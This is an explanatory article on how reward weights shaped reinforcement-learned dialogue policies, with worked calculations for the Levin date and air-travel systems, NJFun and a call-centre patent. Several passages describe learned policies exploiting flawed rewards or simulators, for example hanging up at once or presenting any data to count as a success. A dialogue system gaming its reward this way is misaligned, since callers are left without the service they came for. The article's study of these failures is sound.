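# Turn penalties, success rewards and the faulty dialogue policies they produced

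## How a dialogue policy was scored and trained

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. Until the late 1990s, designers wrote the rules for these systems by hand. Researchers then began to let a program learn what to do next by trial and error, guided by a numerical score that usually subtracted a little for every turn and added a lot for success. Some of the programs trained this way hung up on callers, made needless checks or skipped important ones. Whether the score caused these faults depends on how such a conversation runs and how a program learns from it.

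### One conversation and its return

Most of these systems fill slots, which are pieces of information the system must obtain, such as a departure city. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, list six slots for air travel, each with a stock question like "From what city are you leaving?" Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then searched a database and reported the result.

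Suppose a caller wants to fly from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday. The system asks for the departure city, the caller says "Boston", and the speech recogniser returns "Austin" with a low confidence score. The system asks whether the caller is leaving from Austin, and the caller says no, from Boston. The system then asks two more questions to get the destination and the day. It searches its database and offers a flight, which the caller accepts, and then it says goodbye. The system has taken six turns, including the goodbye.

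The state is the system's record of which slots hold a value, how confident the recogniser was, and which values the caller has confirmed so far. The available actions are ask, confirm, search, offer and close. The dialogue policy is the rule that picks the next action from the current state. The return is the sum of all rewards in one dialogue, which training tries to maximise. If each turn subtracts 1 and a completed booking adds 20, the six-turn Boston call has a return of 20 − 6 = 14. A policy that skipped the check on Austin would have used one fewer turn but offered a flight from the wrong city. If the caller had given up at that point, the return would have been −5.

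Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many add a discount factor slightly below 1, which shrinks later rewards. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used 0.99, which takes about 5% off a reward five turns away and so has little effect in a short call. Mishearing matters more, because word error rates are 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as public spaces and cars, according to *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013). Later systems therefore kept a probability for each possible state instead of recording a single state, so that they could consider both Boston and Austin until there was enough evidence to choose between them.

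### Learning by trial, mostly on simulated callers

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions and favouring those that led to high returns. In one simple version that Young and colleagues describe, the program records the average return that followed each action in each state, across all dialogues. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but sometimes takes a random one so that it can compare actions it would otherwise never try. It makes these random choices less often as training goes on.

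The number of state-action pairs grows fast. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) describes a computer-sales system that Pietquin and Renals built in 2002. The system had seven slots, each with three possible values for the recogniser's confidence, which makes 2,187 states. With 24 actions, it had more than 52,000 pairs to learn about. Young and colleagues estimate that a practical system needed on the order of 100,000 training dialogues.

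Few laboratories could recruit people on that scale, and Frampton and Lemon add that real callers will not put up with a program trying out unreasonable actions. Researchers therefore wrote user simulators, programs that play the caller. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the common "agenda-based" design, in which the simulator draws a goal at random, keeps a stack of things it still has to tell or ask, and responds by fixed rules. It usually exchanges coded messages with the system instead of speech, and an error model may corrupt some of them to imitate mishearing. Designers also had to decide how patient a simulated caller should be. Pietquin and Renals's simulated caller could hang up, and became more likely to do so each time it had to repeat a value, but they set all its probabilities by intuition.

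### Grounding and confirmation

The question about Austin is an instance of grounding, in which speaker and listener make sure that one has understood the other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides every contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of its recorded examples, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two"; the listener repeats it, hears "yes" and says thanks. People ground to a standard "sufficient for current purposes" rather than to certainty, and they try to keep the joint effort low. Each extra turn adds to that effort.

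A turn penalty counts that effort, or part of it, against the policy, but the benefit of the effort is harder to score. In slot-filling systems the main form of grounding is confirmation, a system question that checks a value the recogniser returned. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?") from implicit confirmation, which includes the value in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" A caller can correct an explicit question with a plain "no", but such questions are slow and awkward. One handwritten compromise uses the recogniser's confidence to choose between them. The system rejects the utterance when confidence is very low, confirms explicitly above a first threshold and implicitly above a second, and does not confirm at all above a third.

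A policy trained on turns and success has to learn something like these thresholds from the return alone, which doesn't directly measure understanding. A confirmation uses a turn, so it improves the expected return only if it raises the chance of success enough to outweigh the turn penalty. This sets another threshold, for when to confirm.

### When another turn pays

According to Kwan and colleagues, most of the work they surveyed used a large reward for success, a large penalty for failure and a small penalty for each turn. Young and colleagues and Casanueva and colleagues both give an example with no failure penalty, in which a dialogue scores 20 points if it succeeds, minus one point per turn. Designers seldom derived these reward weights from data. Frampton and Lemon found that most set them "in a fairly ad hoc manner", which matters a good deal if learned policies are as sensitive to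 the weights as the researcher Tim Paek claimed.

Suppose the user's task is not yet done. The policy can end the dialogue, or it can continue for T more turns and then succeed with probability p. Rewards already collected are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice.

- Closing now means certain failure and brings −F.
- Going on brings, on average, pS − (1 − p)F − cT.

Going on is better when the second amount exceeds the first. Adding F to both sides leaves

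p(S + F) > cT.

With S = 20, F = 0, c = 1 and T = 8, the condition is 20p > 8, so p must exceed 0.4. Raising the failure penalty F to 20 lowers this threshold to 0.2, because hanging up then incurs that penalty. If F is 0 and the turn penalty c rises from 1 to 3, the threshold becomes 1.2, which no probability can reach. The policy with the highest return would then always hang up when eight turns remained, however well the call was going.

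Both p and T depend on how well the policy handles the remaining turns, although the inequality treats them as given. A half-trained policy that picks its questions almost at random may have a p of 0.1 in a state from which a competent one would nearly always succeed. At that stage of its training, closing has the higher return.

A policy is sometimes right to hang up. If the line is so bad that even a good policy has a one-in-ten chance of success, eight more turns mostly waste the caller's time, and ending the call quickly or transferring it to a person is better service. Some designers accounted for this in the reward. In their flight-booking system, Frampton and Lemon subtracted 50 points for transferring the call to a human operator and 5 for each system turn, so a transfer was penalized as much as ten turns.

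### Four faults

Premature closing means ending the dialogue before the user's task is done. It counts as a fault if a sensible continuation would probably have completed the task. In the extreme case, the system opens by saying goodbye, as some policies did in work by Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert.

A less blatant fault is to answer before establishing what the user wants. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) describes agents trained to identify a film from details the user remembered, with a reward of up to 2 for success and penalties of 1 for failure and 0.1 per turn. One agent received no information about how uncertain the system's interpretation of the user's words was. It tended to present its list as soon as only a few films matched, even when they were the wrong films. On the largest database it averaged 2.88 turns and a 62%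 success rate, against 3.65 turns and 68% for an agent that did receive the information. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.53 against 0.62. So even with the turn penalty, hurrying did not bring a higher reward overall; the hurried agent lacked the information it needed to tell a safe guess from a risky one.

The other two faults concern grounding. The policy may skip a confirmation and act on a doubtful value such as Austin, or it may over-confirm, asking the user to check a string of values that were never in doubt. A turn penalty discourages over-confirmation, so this fault probably arises where the designer also rewards confirmed slots or penalizes mistakes far more than turns. Repeating a question that has already failed is a similar fault. When Frampton and Lemon tested policies on real users, repetition was very likely to frustrate the users, whose irritated, over-articulated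 speech then caused further recognition errors.

### Weights, learner or measurement

An engineer can't tell from a transcript alone what caused any of these faults. The weights may make the bad policy the highest-scoring one. The weights may also be tolerable, but the learner fails to reach a good policy. Or the success measure or the simulator may miss something that users need, so that a bad policy scores well. The computer scientist Andrew Ng divided the possible causes similarly in teaching slides about an autonomous helicopter. If a controller trained in simulation flies much worse than the human pilot, the engineer can improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the learning algorithm, and has to work out which of these is needed.

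When the reward weights cause a bad policy, as with the turn penalty of 3 in the example above, more training does not help, because a better learner only finds that policy sooner. A designer can check for this by using the same reward to score a policy that serves users well. If that policy scores lower than the bad one, the reward needs changing, and if it scores higher, the problem is in the learning.

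Casanueva and colleagues in effect ran this check across 18 simulated tasks, scoring each dialogue 20 points for success minus one point per turn. A handwritten policy completed 92.1% of dialogues, with an average reward of 9.8. A neural-network learner called A2C completed 48.6%, with an average reward of 0.4, after 4,000 training dialogues per task. The better policy scored much higher, so the reward ranked the two policies correctly and A2C had failed to optimise it. Other learners did better with the same reward. The best, GP-SARSA, completed 80.7% of dialogues, with an average reward of 7.3.

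A2C's worst result came in a laptop-shopping task with a 15% error rate and no built-in limits on which actions it could try. It succeeded in 27.3% of dialogues and scored −6.0 on average, while the handwritten policy scored 8.7 on the same task. Under the same formula, a dialogue that fails after a single turn scores −1, so a policy that said goodbye at once and helped nobody would have outscored A2C by five points. The researchers did not observe this comparison, which is only arithmetic, but it explains how a learner could settle on a degenerate policy that fails its users yet beats everything it has tried so far, even when a good policy would score far higher under the same weights.

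The film-search project had a simpler version of the same problem. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* includes an "end-to-end" agent, which had to learn both how to interpret the user and what to ask. When it started from random settings on a moderately sized database, it almost always failed, because a failure did not show whether the questions or the search results had been wrong. The researchers first trained it to imitate a handwritten agent, and only then had it learn from reward. After that, it reached 83% success in simulation on the two middle-sized databases.

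Measurement can fail even when the weights and the learner are sound. Frampton and Lemon point out that Levin and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful once the system had presented any data at all. That was safe as long as the simulated callers were never misheard, but the same rule would give full marks to a system that misheard a caller and presented a flight from Austin. Young and colleagues also warn that policy training is very good at exploiting inconsistencies in a simulated user, so a policy can score very well on the simulator that trained it and then do poorly with real users. They suggest testing on a different simulator. The end-to-end film agent had the highest success rate of its group in simulation, but with real people it succeeded less often and took more turns, largely because they used words outside the simulator's small vocabulary. The success rate of a simpler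 agent from the same project, which used a handwritten component to interpret the user, fell only from 80% to 74%.

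## When hanging up was the cheapest dialogue

In a small enough system, a designer can work out on paper whether the weights make hanging up the best policy. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, gave an example of this size, in which closing the dialogue at once was the best available policy when speech recognition was poor. They then trained a larger system for air travel, which learned the same policy early in training but later replaced it.

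Both systems used costs instead of rewards. Their policies were trained to minimise expected total cost, which is the same as maximising a return made up of negative numbers.

### A date in two slots

The small system has to obtain a day and a month from the caller. Its cost function charges Wi for every interaction, including the closing one, We for every wrong value and Wf for every value still missing at the end:

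cost = Wi × interactions + We × wrong values + Wf × missing values

Levin and colleagues compared three strategies:

- Close at once. This takes one interaction and leaves both values missing, so it costs Wi + 2Wf.
- Ask one open question, such as "What date?", and close. This takes two interactions. The recogniser gets each value wrong with probability p1, so the expected cost is 2Wi + 2·p1·We.
- Ask for the day, ask for the month, and close. This takes three interactions, with an error probability of p2 for each value, so the expected cost is 3Wi + 2·p2·We.

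Normally p2 is lower than p1, because a recogniser that expects only a month has fewer words to choose between.

Closing at once costs less than the open question when Wi + 2Wf < 2Wi + 2·p1·We, which rearranges to

p1 > (Wf − Wi/2) / We.

It costs less than the two specific questions when Wi + 2Wf < 3Wi + 2·p2·We, or

p2 > (Wf − Wi) / We.

Closing is the cheapest of the three when both conditions hold. If Wf is less than half of Wi, both right-hand sides are negative, so closing is cheapest even if the recogniser makes no errors, and the weights are plainly wrong. If Wf is at least We + Wi/2, the first condition would need a probability above 1, so closing is never cheapest, even with a very bad recogniser. Between these limits, whether closing is cheapest depends on the error rates.

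The table gives expected costs for some illustrative numbers, with Wi = 1 and We = 5 throughout.

| p1 | p2 | Wf | Close at once | One open question | Two specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 | 7 | **3** | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | **5** |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 3 | **7** | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 5 | 11 | 8 | **7.5** |

With Wf at 3, each strategy has the lowest total charge at some level of recognition accuracy. The open question is best when the recogniser is reliable, and the specific questions are best when it is less so. When p1 reaches 0.6, the open question gains nothing, because the expected charge for a wrong value is 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as the charge for a missing value. At p2 = 0.45, the specific questions have an expected error charge of 2.25 per value, which saves 0.75 on each value and 1.5 on both. But they take two more turns than closing does,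 which adds 2, so closing has the lower total by 0.5.

Raising Wf from 3 to 5 makes closing the most heavily penalized strategy by a wide margin. Closing is the best strategy when Wf is below 3.25, so a designer who picked 3 instead of 3.5 would get a system that hangs up on everyone.

### When giving up is sound

Levin and colleagues are right that, given their cost function and the three strategies, closing the dialogue immediately is optimal when recognition is bad enough. Whether it is also good service depends on the consequences of recording a wrong date and of ending the call without a date.

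If the two recognition errors are independent, then at p2 = 0.45 the specific questions produce a fully correct date in 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of calls. The cost function scores the month and day separately, so a correct month with a wrong day gets half the credit, although it is of little use to a caller who wants a flight. In this respect, the function scores asking too favorably. A system that booked a ticket without confirming the date would get the date wrong for about seven callers in ten, and hanging up on them would probably do less harm.

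In a timetable enquiry, a missing value is worse than a wrong one, because a caller who hears the departures for the wrong day can notice the mistake and ask again, while a caller who hears only "goodbye" has learned nothing. Wf should therefore be higher than We. Once it is higher by half the turn penalty, closing the dialogue can't be the best policy at any error rate. The weights of 5 and 3 make a missing value 60% as bad as a wrong one, which may suit ticket sales but not timetable enquiries.

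Closing the dialogue is "optimal" here only in comparison with two ways of asking for the date. None of the three strategies asks the caller to confirm the recognised date, lets the caller type it on the keypad or passes the call to a person. With error rates of 45% to 60%, most designers would try one of these options before accepting a system that hangs up.

Being able to pass the call to a person changes the calculation most. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied VoiceDialer, a system at Microsoft that recognised which of more than 20,000 names a caller had said and connected the call. In a log of about 60,000 sessions, the system put the caller through to the right person in 45%, while callers asked for an operator in 25% and hung up in 13%. They used the log to train models that predicted, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long it would take. They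 then simulated a policy that transferred the caller as soon as continuing with the system would probably take longer than waiting for an operator.

Horvitz and Paek tried waiting times from zero to 120 seconds. With no wait, the policy transferred all the test callers who had eventually asked for an operator, before they asked. As the wait grew, it transferred fewer of them early and left more with the automated system. With no queue, the policy ended the automated conversation about as readily as the date system does when recognition is bad. This was sensible because an operator took over. Horvitz and Paek assumed that the operator would help immediately and accurately, so the caller lost only the time in the queue. If nobody takes over, the caller loses the whole service, and Wf has to be large enough to reflect that.

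### The air-travel system learns to say goodbye

The second system in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* had to help a caller find a flight. It could open with a general question ("How can I help you?"), ask for a particular slot, query the database, present the results, ask the caller to relax a constraint ("Do you mind considering other airlines?") or end the dialogue. Its state recorded which slots were filled, how many records the last query had returned and whether the system had presented any data.

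The cost function had four terms:

cost = Wi × turns + Wr × records retrieved + Wo × f(records presented) + Ws × (1 if the system presented no data, otherwise 0)

The function f is zero up to a reasonable number of records and then rises steeply. Frampton and Lemon explain that this number depends on the medium. It is smaller for speech than for a screen, since few callers can follow a long list of flights read aloud.

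The simulated caller kept to one goal throughout a dialogue but replied partly at random. For instance, one probability determined how often it named an airline when asked for a departure time. Frampton and Lemon note that an existing collection of air-travel dialogues could supply only the probabilities for the caller's opening reply, because the system in those recordings never took the initiative. The researchers set the others by intuition. They also left out recognition errors, so the system received every value as the caller gave it. The simulation therefore lacked the reason for hanging up in the date example, which was a recogniser too poor to be worth using.

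Even so, the first strategy the learner found, after only a few dialogues, was to close at once. It learned to relax constraints after about ten epochs (rounds of training), or about 1,000 dialogues. It reached its final strategy after 23 epochs, or roughly 2,300 dialogues at the same rate.

The system first learned to close the dialogue at once because an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and random behaviour incurred high penalties. Such a policy may query the database before it has asked anything, read out an enormous list, or ask for the same city twice and then close without presenting a flight. Closing at once always incurs a penalty of Wi + Ws, so one trial is enough to measure it. That penalty is lower than the penalties for the long, failed dialogues that follow most other openings.

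For a rough estimate, suppose that every action counts as a turn and that the policy opens with a question, then picks among the six kinds of action with equal probability. Each later turn has a one in six chance of closing the dialogue, so the dialogue lasts seven turns on average, including the opening question. To present any data, the policy must query the database before it closes, then present the result before it closes. Each step has even odds, so the policy presents data in one dialogue out of four. The expected cost is 7Wi + ¾Ws, plus the cost of records. Even if records add no cost, this is lower than Wi + Ws only if Ws is more than 24 times Wi.

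Suppose a trained policy opens with the same question, always succeeds and takes six turns. Ignoring the penalties for records, its total penalty is 6Wi, which is lower than the penalty for closing if Ws is more than 5Wi. So for any failure penalty between 5Wi and 24Wi, closing is better at the start of training but worse at the end, even though the weights never change.

### How the learner moved on

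To leave this stage, the learner had to keep trying openings other than goodbye. The algorithm was a Monte Carlo method, which averages the total costs of finished dialogues. Such a learner usually improves first in states near the end of the dialogue. Once a query has returned a handful of flights, the policy only has to present them and close, which it can learn in a few trials. The average cost of querying the database then falls because better behaviour follows it, and the average cost of asking questions that narrow the query falls next. Relaxing a constraint is useful only when a query has returned no flights. A half-trained policy probably seldom reached that state while handling the rest of the dialogue well, which would explain the 1,000 dialogues.

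A policy that always ends the dialogue on its first turn and never experiments doesn't reach these later states, so its bad estimates for them never improve. Experimenting helps only if it occasionally leads to a success, which did not happen for a cinema-booking agent that other researchers trained years later. The designers of NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, avoided the problem by removing the goodbye action from the policy's choices.

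The final air-travel strategy began with the general question, then asked for the origin, destination or airline if any was still missing, and queried the database. If no flights matched, it relaxed the constraint on airline or departure time. If too many matched, it asked for another constraint, such as departure time. Once the number of flights was reasonable, it presented them and ended the dialogue. Levin and colleagues considered this similar to strategies that several research groups had designed by hand.

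That resemblance is most of the evidence that the strategy was good. Frampton and Lemon object that the researchers reported no average reward for the learned strategy and did not compare it with any other. The researchers tested it only on the simulator used to train it, never on real callers. Frampton and Lemon also noticed that the strategy was inefficient, because it asked for all three constraints even when the first answers had already reduced the matches to one flight or none. This was probably because the state recorded the number of matches only after a query, so the policy could not use that number to decide when to stop asking.

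### What the success term left to the other weights

Since any data satisfied the success term, a call counted as a full success even if the caller wanted one airline and reluctantly accepted another, or heard about a few flights at the wrong time of day. The term did not reward the policy for finding out where the caller wanted to go.

That reason came from the two penalties for records. A query without constraints returned far too many flights, and each answer from the caller shortened the list. If Wr and Wo were both zero, the successful dialogue with the lowest total penalty would have three actions: query the database with no constraints, present everything in it and close. Its penalty would be 3Wi, and it would count as a success, though no caller could use the result. This follows from the formula, and the researchers did not report any such run. With the penalties in place, the policy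 learned to ask sensible questions because the answers shortened the list. This did no harm in the simulation, because the answers were always correct and a shorter list was also more relevant.

The size of Ws also mattered. In the six-turn illustration, if the failure penalty had been smaller than the penalty for five turns, closing at once would have kept the lowest total penalty however competent the learner became. The learner stopped hanging up partly because it became more competent and partly because the researchers had chosen weights that rewarded competence.

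### Putting the weights into money

Levin and colleagues left open how a designer should choose the weights, but suggested money as a common unit. The question was still open six years later, when Paek (2006) warned in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that commercial developers might find the weights too hard to set.

Pieraccini returned to the idea of money as one of five inventors on a patent for commercial telephone systems. Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues (2014), in *System and method for optimizing call flows of a spoken dialog system*, write the saving from one call as

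saving = W_A × A − W_T × T,

where A is 1 if the system handled the call without a human agent and 0 if it did not, T is the length of the call, W_A is the saving from an automated call and W_T is the cost of running the system per unit of time. In their example, a human agent costs $12.50 for a call and the automated system costs 15 cents a minute. Dividing one by the other gives about 83 minutes, or 5,000 seconds, the length at which an automated call would cost as much as it saved. The reward can then be written in seconds, as 5,000 × A − T.

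The patent's weights make the system far more persistent than the usual research weights do. Suppose a call needs another five minutes. Under the patent's weights, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 300/5,000, or 6%. If a turn takes 15 seconds, five minutes is 20 turns. Under the common scheme of 20 points for success and minus one per turn, the penalties for those turns would cancel the whole reward even if success were certain. On that scale, the patent's success reward of 5,000 seconds would be about 333 points.

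Suendermann and colleagues used this reward to choose among call paths that designers had written, rather than to learn a whole policy. Their method assigns live calls to these paths at random and gradually sends more of them to the path that is probably the best. It could settle on hanging up only if a designer had written that as one of the paths.

The prices are also the company's, and the caller's time counts only through the cost of running the system. With an 88% chance of failure, the company would just break even on another ten minutes, but few callers would agree to stay on the line. The patent cites a general belief that automation rate and call length correlate with user experience, since people prefer to complete a task and to do it quickly. The relative weight of the two measures is set for each client company, according to how important that company thinks they are.

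## Taking the goodbye action away

A group at AT&T Labs built NJFun, the New Jersey telephone guide, around 2000. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) explain that they did not want NJFun to be able to open a call by saying goodbye, as Levin's simulated system could. They left the goodbye off the list of actions the policy could choose from, rather than adjusting the reward to discourage it. They also made the other obvious decisions by hand, and used learning only where experienced designers disagreed.

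Leaving out the goodbye action was partly a courtesy to callers. NJFun learned from real people, and during training it chose at random among the allowed actions. If goodbye had been a third option for the system's first action, about 100 of the 311 training calls would have ended immediately. So each allowed action had to make sense to a caller, whatever the system had done before.

### What was left to learn

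NJFun has three slots: the activity, the town and the time of day. A handwritten program asks for them in that order, then searches the database. It asks for each slot at most twice. If it still has no value, it moves on and leaves that slot open in the search, so that any value matches.

The policy decides two things within this fixed sequence: the type of initiative, meaning how much freedom the caller gets in answering, and whether to confirm a value or accept it and go on. For the first, the system can ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", and listen for all three slots at once. It can also ask for a specific slot, and listen either for that slot alone or for the others as well.

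The state has seven features, including the current slot, the recogniser's confidence (low, medium or high), how often the system has asked, and whether earlier slots caused trouble. Only 62 states can occur. The policy chooses between two actions in 42 of them. Twelve of these choices are about initiative and 30 are about confirmation. This allows 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion, all of which produce variations of the same reasonable conversation.

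### A reward with no turn penalty

A call earned +1 if the system searched with exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. All earlier turns earned 0. The researchers did not discount rewards, having found that reasonable discount factors did not change the learned policy. A successful call therefore earned the same whether it took three questions or ten.

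This reward has no turn penalty, so hanging up at once could not have been the best policy even if the action had been available. When c is zero in the inequality p(S + F) > cT, the right-hand side is zero, and continuing is better whenever there is any chance of success. Removing the goodbye action saved training calls and spared the callers, but it was not needed to correct the reward weights.

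A reward like this has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalize a policy that keeps asking questions forever. NJFun prevents this by allowing at most two questions per slot. With a confirmation after each question, the caller speaks at most four times per slot and twelve times in all, which is the maximum that Singh and colleagues give for the part of the call before the search.

The same limit is what discourages needless confirmation. A confirmation can do harm if the recogniser mishears the answer. Suppose the caller says "yes" to a correct value and the system hears "no". It discards the value and has only one more chance to get it. Let

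- e be the probability that the value is wrong,
- d the probability that the system correctly hears a "no",
- f the probability that it hears a "yes" as "no", and
- q the probability that asking again produces the right value.

Accepting the value leaves the slot correct with probability 1 − e. Confirming it leaves the slot correct with probability (1 − e)(1 − f + fq) + edq. Confirming is therefore better when

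e·d·q > (1 − e)·f·(1 − q).

The left side is the chance of catching and repairing an error, and the right side is the chance of losing a correct value. If the system could ask without limit, q would be close to 1 and the right side close to zero, so confirming almost everything would be worthwhile.

If d = 0.95, f = 0.03 and q = 0.7, for example, confirming raises the expected return whenever the value has more than about a 1.3% chance of being wrong. Under the common scheme of 20 points for success minus one per turn, the threshold would be about 10%, assuming the other two slots are correct. Some confirmations are still more useful than others under a reward like NJFun's, but many are worthwhile that a turn penalty would rule out.

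Callers annoyed by too many questions could also have affected the reward by hanging up. This was unlikely in the experiment because the callers were AT&T employees working through assigned tasks and had written instructions not to hang up before giving feedback.

### What 311 calls taught the policy

The training group had 54 people, none of them involved in the project. Each had six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The researchers used the resulting 311 dialogues to estimate how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, and how often the call then succeeded. They used this model to compute the policy with the highest expected return.

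The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and gave the caller less freedom when it had to ask for a slot again. It confirmed mainly when confidence was low. It skipped confirming the activity only at the highest of the three confidence levels, but it sometimes skipped confirming the town and the time at a lower level, depending on how the system had been listening and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call.

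"High" confidence was weaker evidence of correct recognition than the name suggests, because the designers had set the levels so that each covered about a third of utterances. In a sample call with the learned policy, a caller asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning, and the recogniser returns all three values correctly with high confidence. The system accepts the activity but confirms the town and the time, so two of its three questions turn out to be unnecessary. These extra questions did not lower the return because there was no turn penalty.

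Litman, Kearns and colleagues report in *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* that the two actions had exactly the same estimated value in several states, so the finished system still chose between them at random. Adding even a very small turn penalty to the reward would have broken any tie between confirming and not confirming in favour of the shorter call.

### More completed tasks

Another 21 people then did the same six tasks with the learned policy, in 124 dialogues. Task completion rose from 52% in training to 64%. The p-value was 0.059, just above the conventional 0.05 significance threshold, so the researchers called the improvement a trend.

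The gain appeared only in people's later calls. Singh and colleagues classed each person's first two calls as novice calls and the other four as expert calls. Task completion on expert calls rose from 46% with the random training policy to 69% with the learned one (p < 0.001). On novice calls it fell from 66% to 55%, but this difference was not significant. The researchers suggested that the policy was slightly tuned to experts, since most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system twice.

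The tasks could also explain this pattern. Everyone did them in the same order, so the "novice" calls were always about a museum in Morristown and an evening cruise from Cape May. With the random policy, people did worse on their later calls than on their first two, although practice should have helped them. The later tasks were probably harder, and the learned policy may have been better at hard tasks.

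Frampton and Lemon object that the comparison was with random choices rather than a good handwritten policy. The researchers had a partial answer. Because the training system chose at random, some of its calls happened to follow a given fixed policy throughout, and the average reward on those calls is a fair estimate of how that policy would do. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) uses these estimates to compare the learned policy with five common designs. Converting the average rewards back into counts gives 10 successes in 12 calls for the learned policy, 7 in 11 for a policy of open questions that always confirmed, and 6 in 15 for one of open questions that never confirmed.

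The figure for the learned policy is too favourable because the same calls were used to select it. A program that picks the best of trillions of policies from 311 calls tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck. The model predicted an average reward of 0.534, which corresponds to 77% completion, but completion in the real test was 64%, the same as the 7 in 11 for always confirming. Eleven calls are very few, but they give little reason to think that the learned policy completed more tasks than always confirming would have. Its advantage may have been shorter calls, which the reward did not count.

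### What happened to the other measures

Singh and colleagues also compared the two groups on measures that the policy had not been trained to improve.

| Measure and range | Random policy | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, as rewarded (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Weak completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Slot accuracy (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
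| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Weak completion is −1 if any slot has a wrong value, and otherwise the number of correct slots. An open slot counts as a smaller fault than a wrong value because the caller still hears the right answer, though in a longer list. Slot accuracy gives one point for a correct value and half a point for an open slot. Both measures are closely related to the one used in the reward, and they improved along with it.

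The callers' ratings did not improve. People gave fewer very good and very bad ratings to the learned policy than to the random one, and the researchers had no firm explanation for this. With only 21 people in the test group, a modest change in satisfaction would have been hard to detect. Callers may also have cared about something the reward left out, such as the number of questions. The eight measures did not include call length, so we can't tell from the results.

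The researchers also recomputed the best policy from the same training calls with weak completion as the reward. It made almost the same choices, though they never tested it on callers. With NJFun's short list of actions, it therefore mattered little whether an open slot counted as a complete failure or a partial one. But neither reward included a turn penalty, so the comparison does not show how much one would have mattered. Litman, Singh and colleagues name the choice of reward as a main limitation of their work in *NJFun*, because their method offers no guidance on it.

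### What the restriction cost

Restricting the actions made the experiment possible. With two sensible options at each choice, 311 calls were enough to train a working policy, whereas Young and colleagues estimated that a practical system needed around 100,000. The system also never hung up on callers or asked them for the same town five times.

But the learner could not correct mistakes in the handwritten part. In one training call, a caller wanted to visit a historic site in Stanhope that morning. The system established the activity after some trouble, then said "Please give me more information", and the caller said nothing. The system asked for the location, and the caller repeated the activity. That used up both attempts, so the system moved on to the time of day. The caller now said "Stanhope", but the recogniser could accept only times and returned nothing. The system eventually searched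 the whole state, found 11 historic sites and received a verdict of "bad". NJFun's policy could only choose how to word the two questions about the town and whether to confirm an answer. Being able to return to the town, or to recognise it later, might have made the call succeed.

A later system suggests that such freedom can be useful. In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson compared two policies for a tourist guide, one handwritten and one learned with the full range of actions available in every state. In 180 dialogues with 18 people, the completion rate as judged by the users was 81.8% with the learned policy and 67.6% with the handwritten one. Dialogues averaged 11.6 turns with the learned policy and 14.9 with the handwritten one. One difference was that the learned policy could skip a slot,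 while the handwritten one kept returning to any empty slot, which caused problems when the system had trouble recognising the user's speech.

Skipping worked partly because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so a search with an empty slot still produced a short list. In a large database it could have been a fault. A cautious designer might well have ruled it out as an obvious mistake. Designers who prune actions in advance have to predict correctly which ones will be useful, and if they prune too much, the learner never tries the actions that would have shown the error.

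Designers can also remove too few actions. Suppose NJFun had a turn penalty and could search the database at any time, but still could not say goodbye. On a bad line, the policy with the highest return might search immediately with all three slots open and read out places from all over New Jersey. This would fail the task under NJFun's definition of success, just as hanging up would, and take almost as little time. NJFun's fixed order of questions prevented this too, but designers of a system with more freedom would have to find and remove every action that could substitute for goodbye.

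## Putting a price on confirming and on giving up

The designers of NJFun could rule out bad actions in advance because the program's state was always known. This is harder in a system that keeps a probability for every possible state. Confirming "Boston" makes sense only if the caller has mentioned Boston, and such a system can only assign a probability to that. Williams, Poupart and Young (2005), in *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations*, therefore left every action available at every turn of a simulated ticket-booking system and subtracted points for unsuitable ones.

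### A charge for each kind of mistake

The simulated caller wants to travel from one of three cities, A, B and C, to another, so there are six possible trips. The system gives each trip a probability, called a belief, which starts at one in six. It can greet the caller, ask for either city, confirm a particular city, book one of the six trips or give up. After each reply, it raises its belief in the trips that would make that reply likely and lowers its belief in the others. Two consistent replies can therefore outweigh one that the recogniser got wrong.

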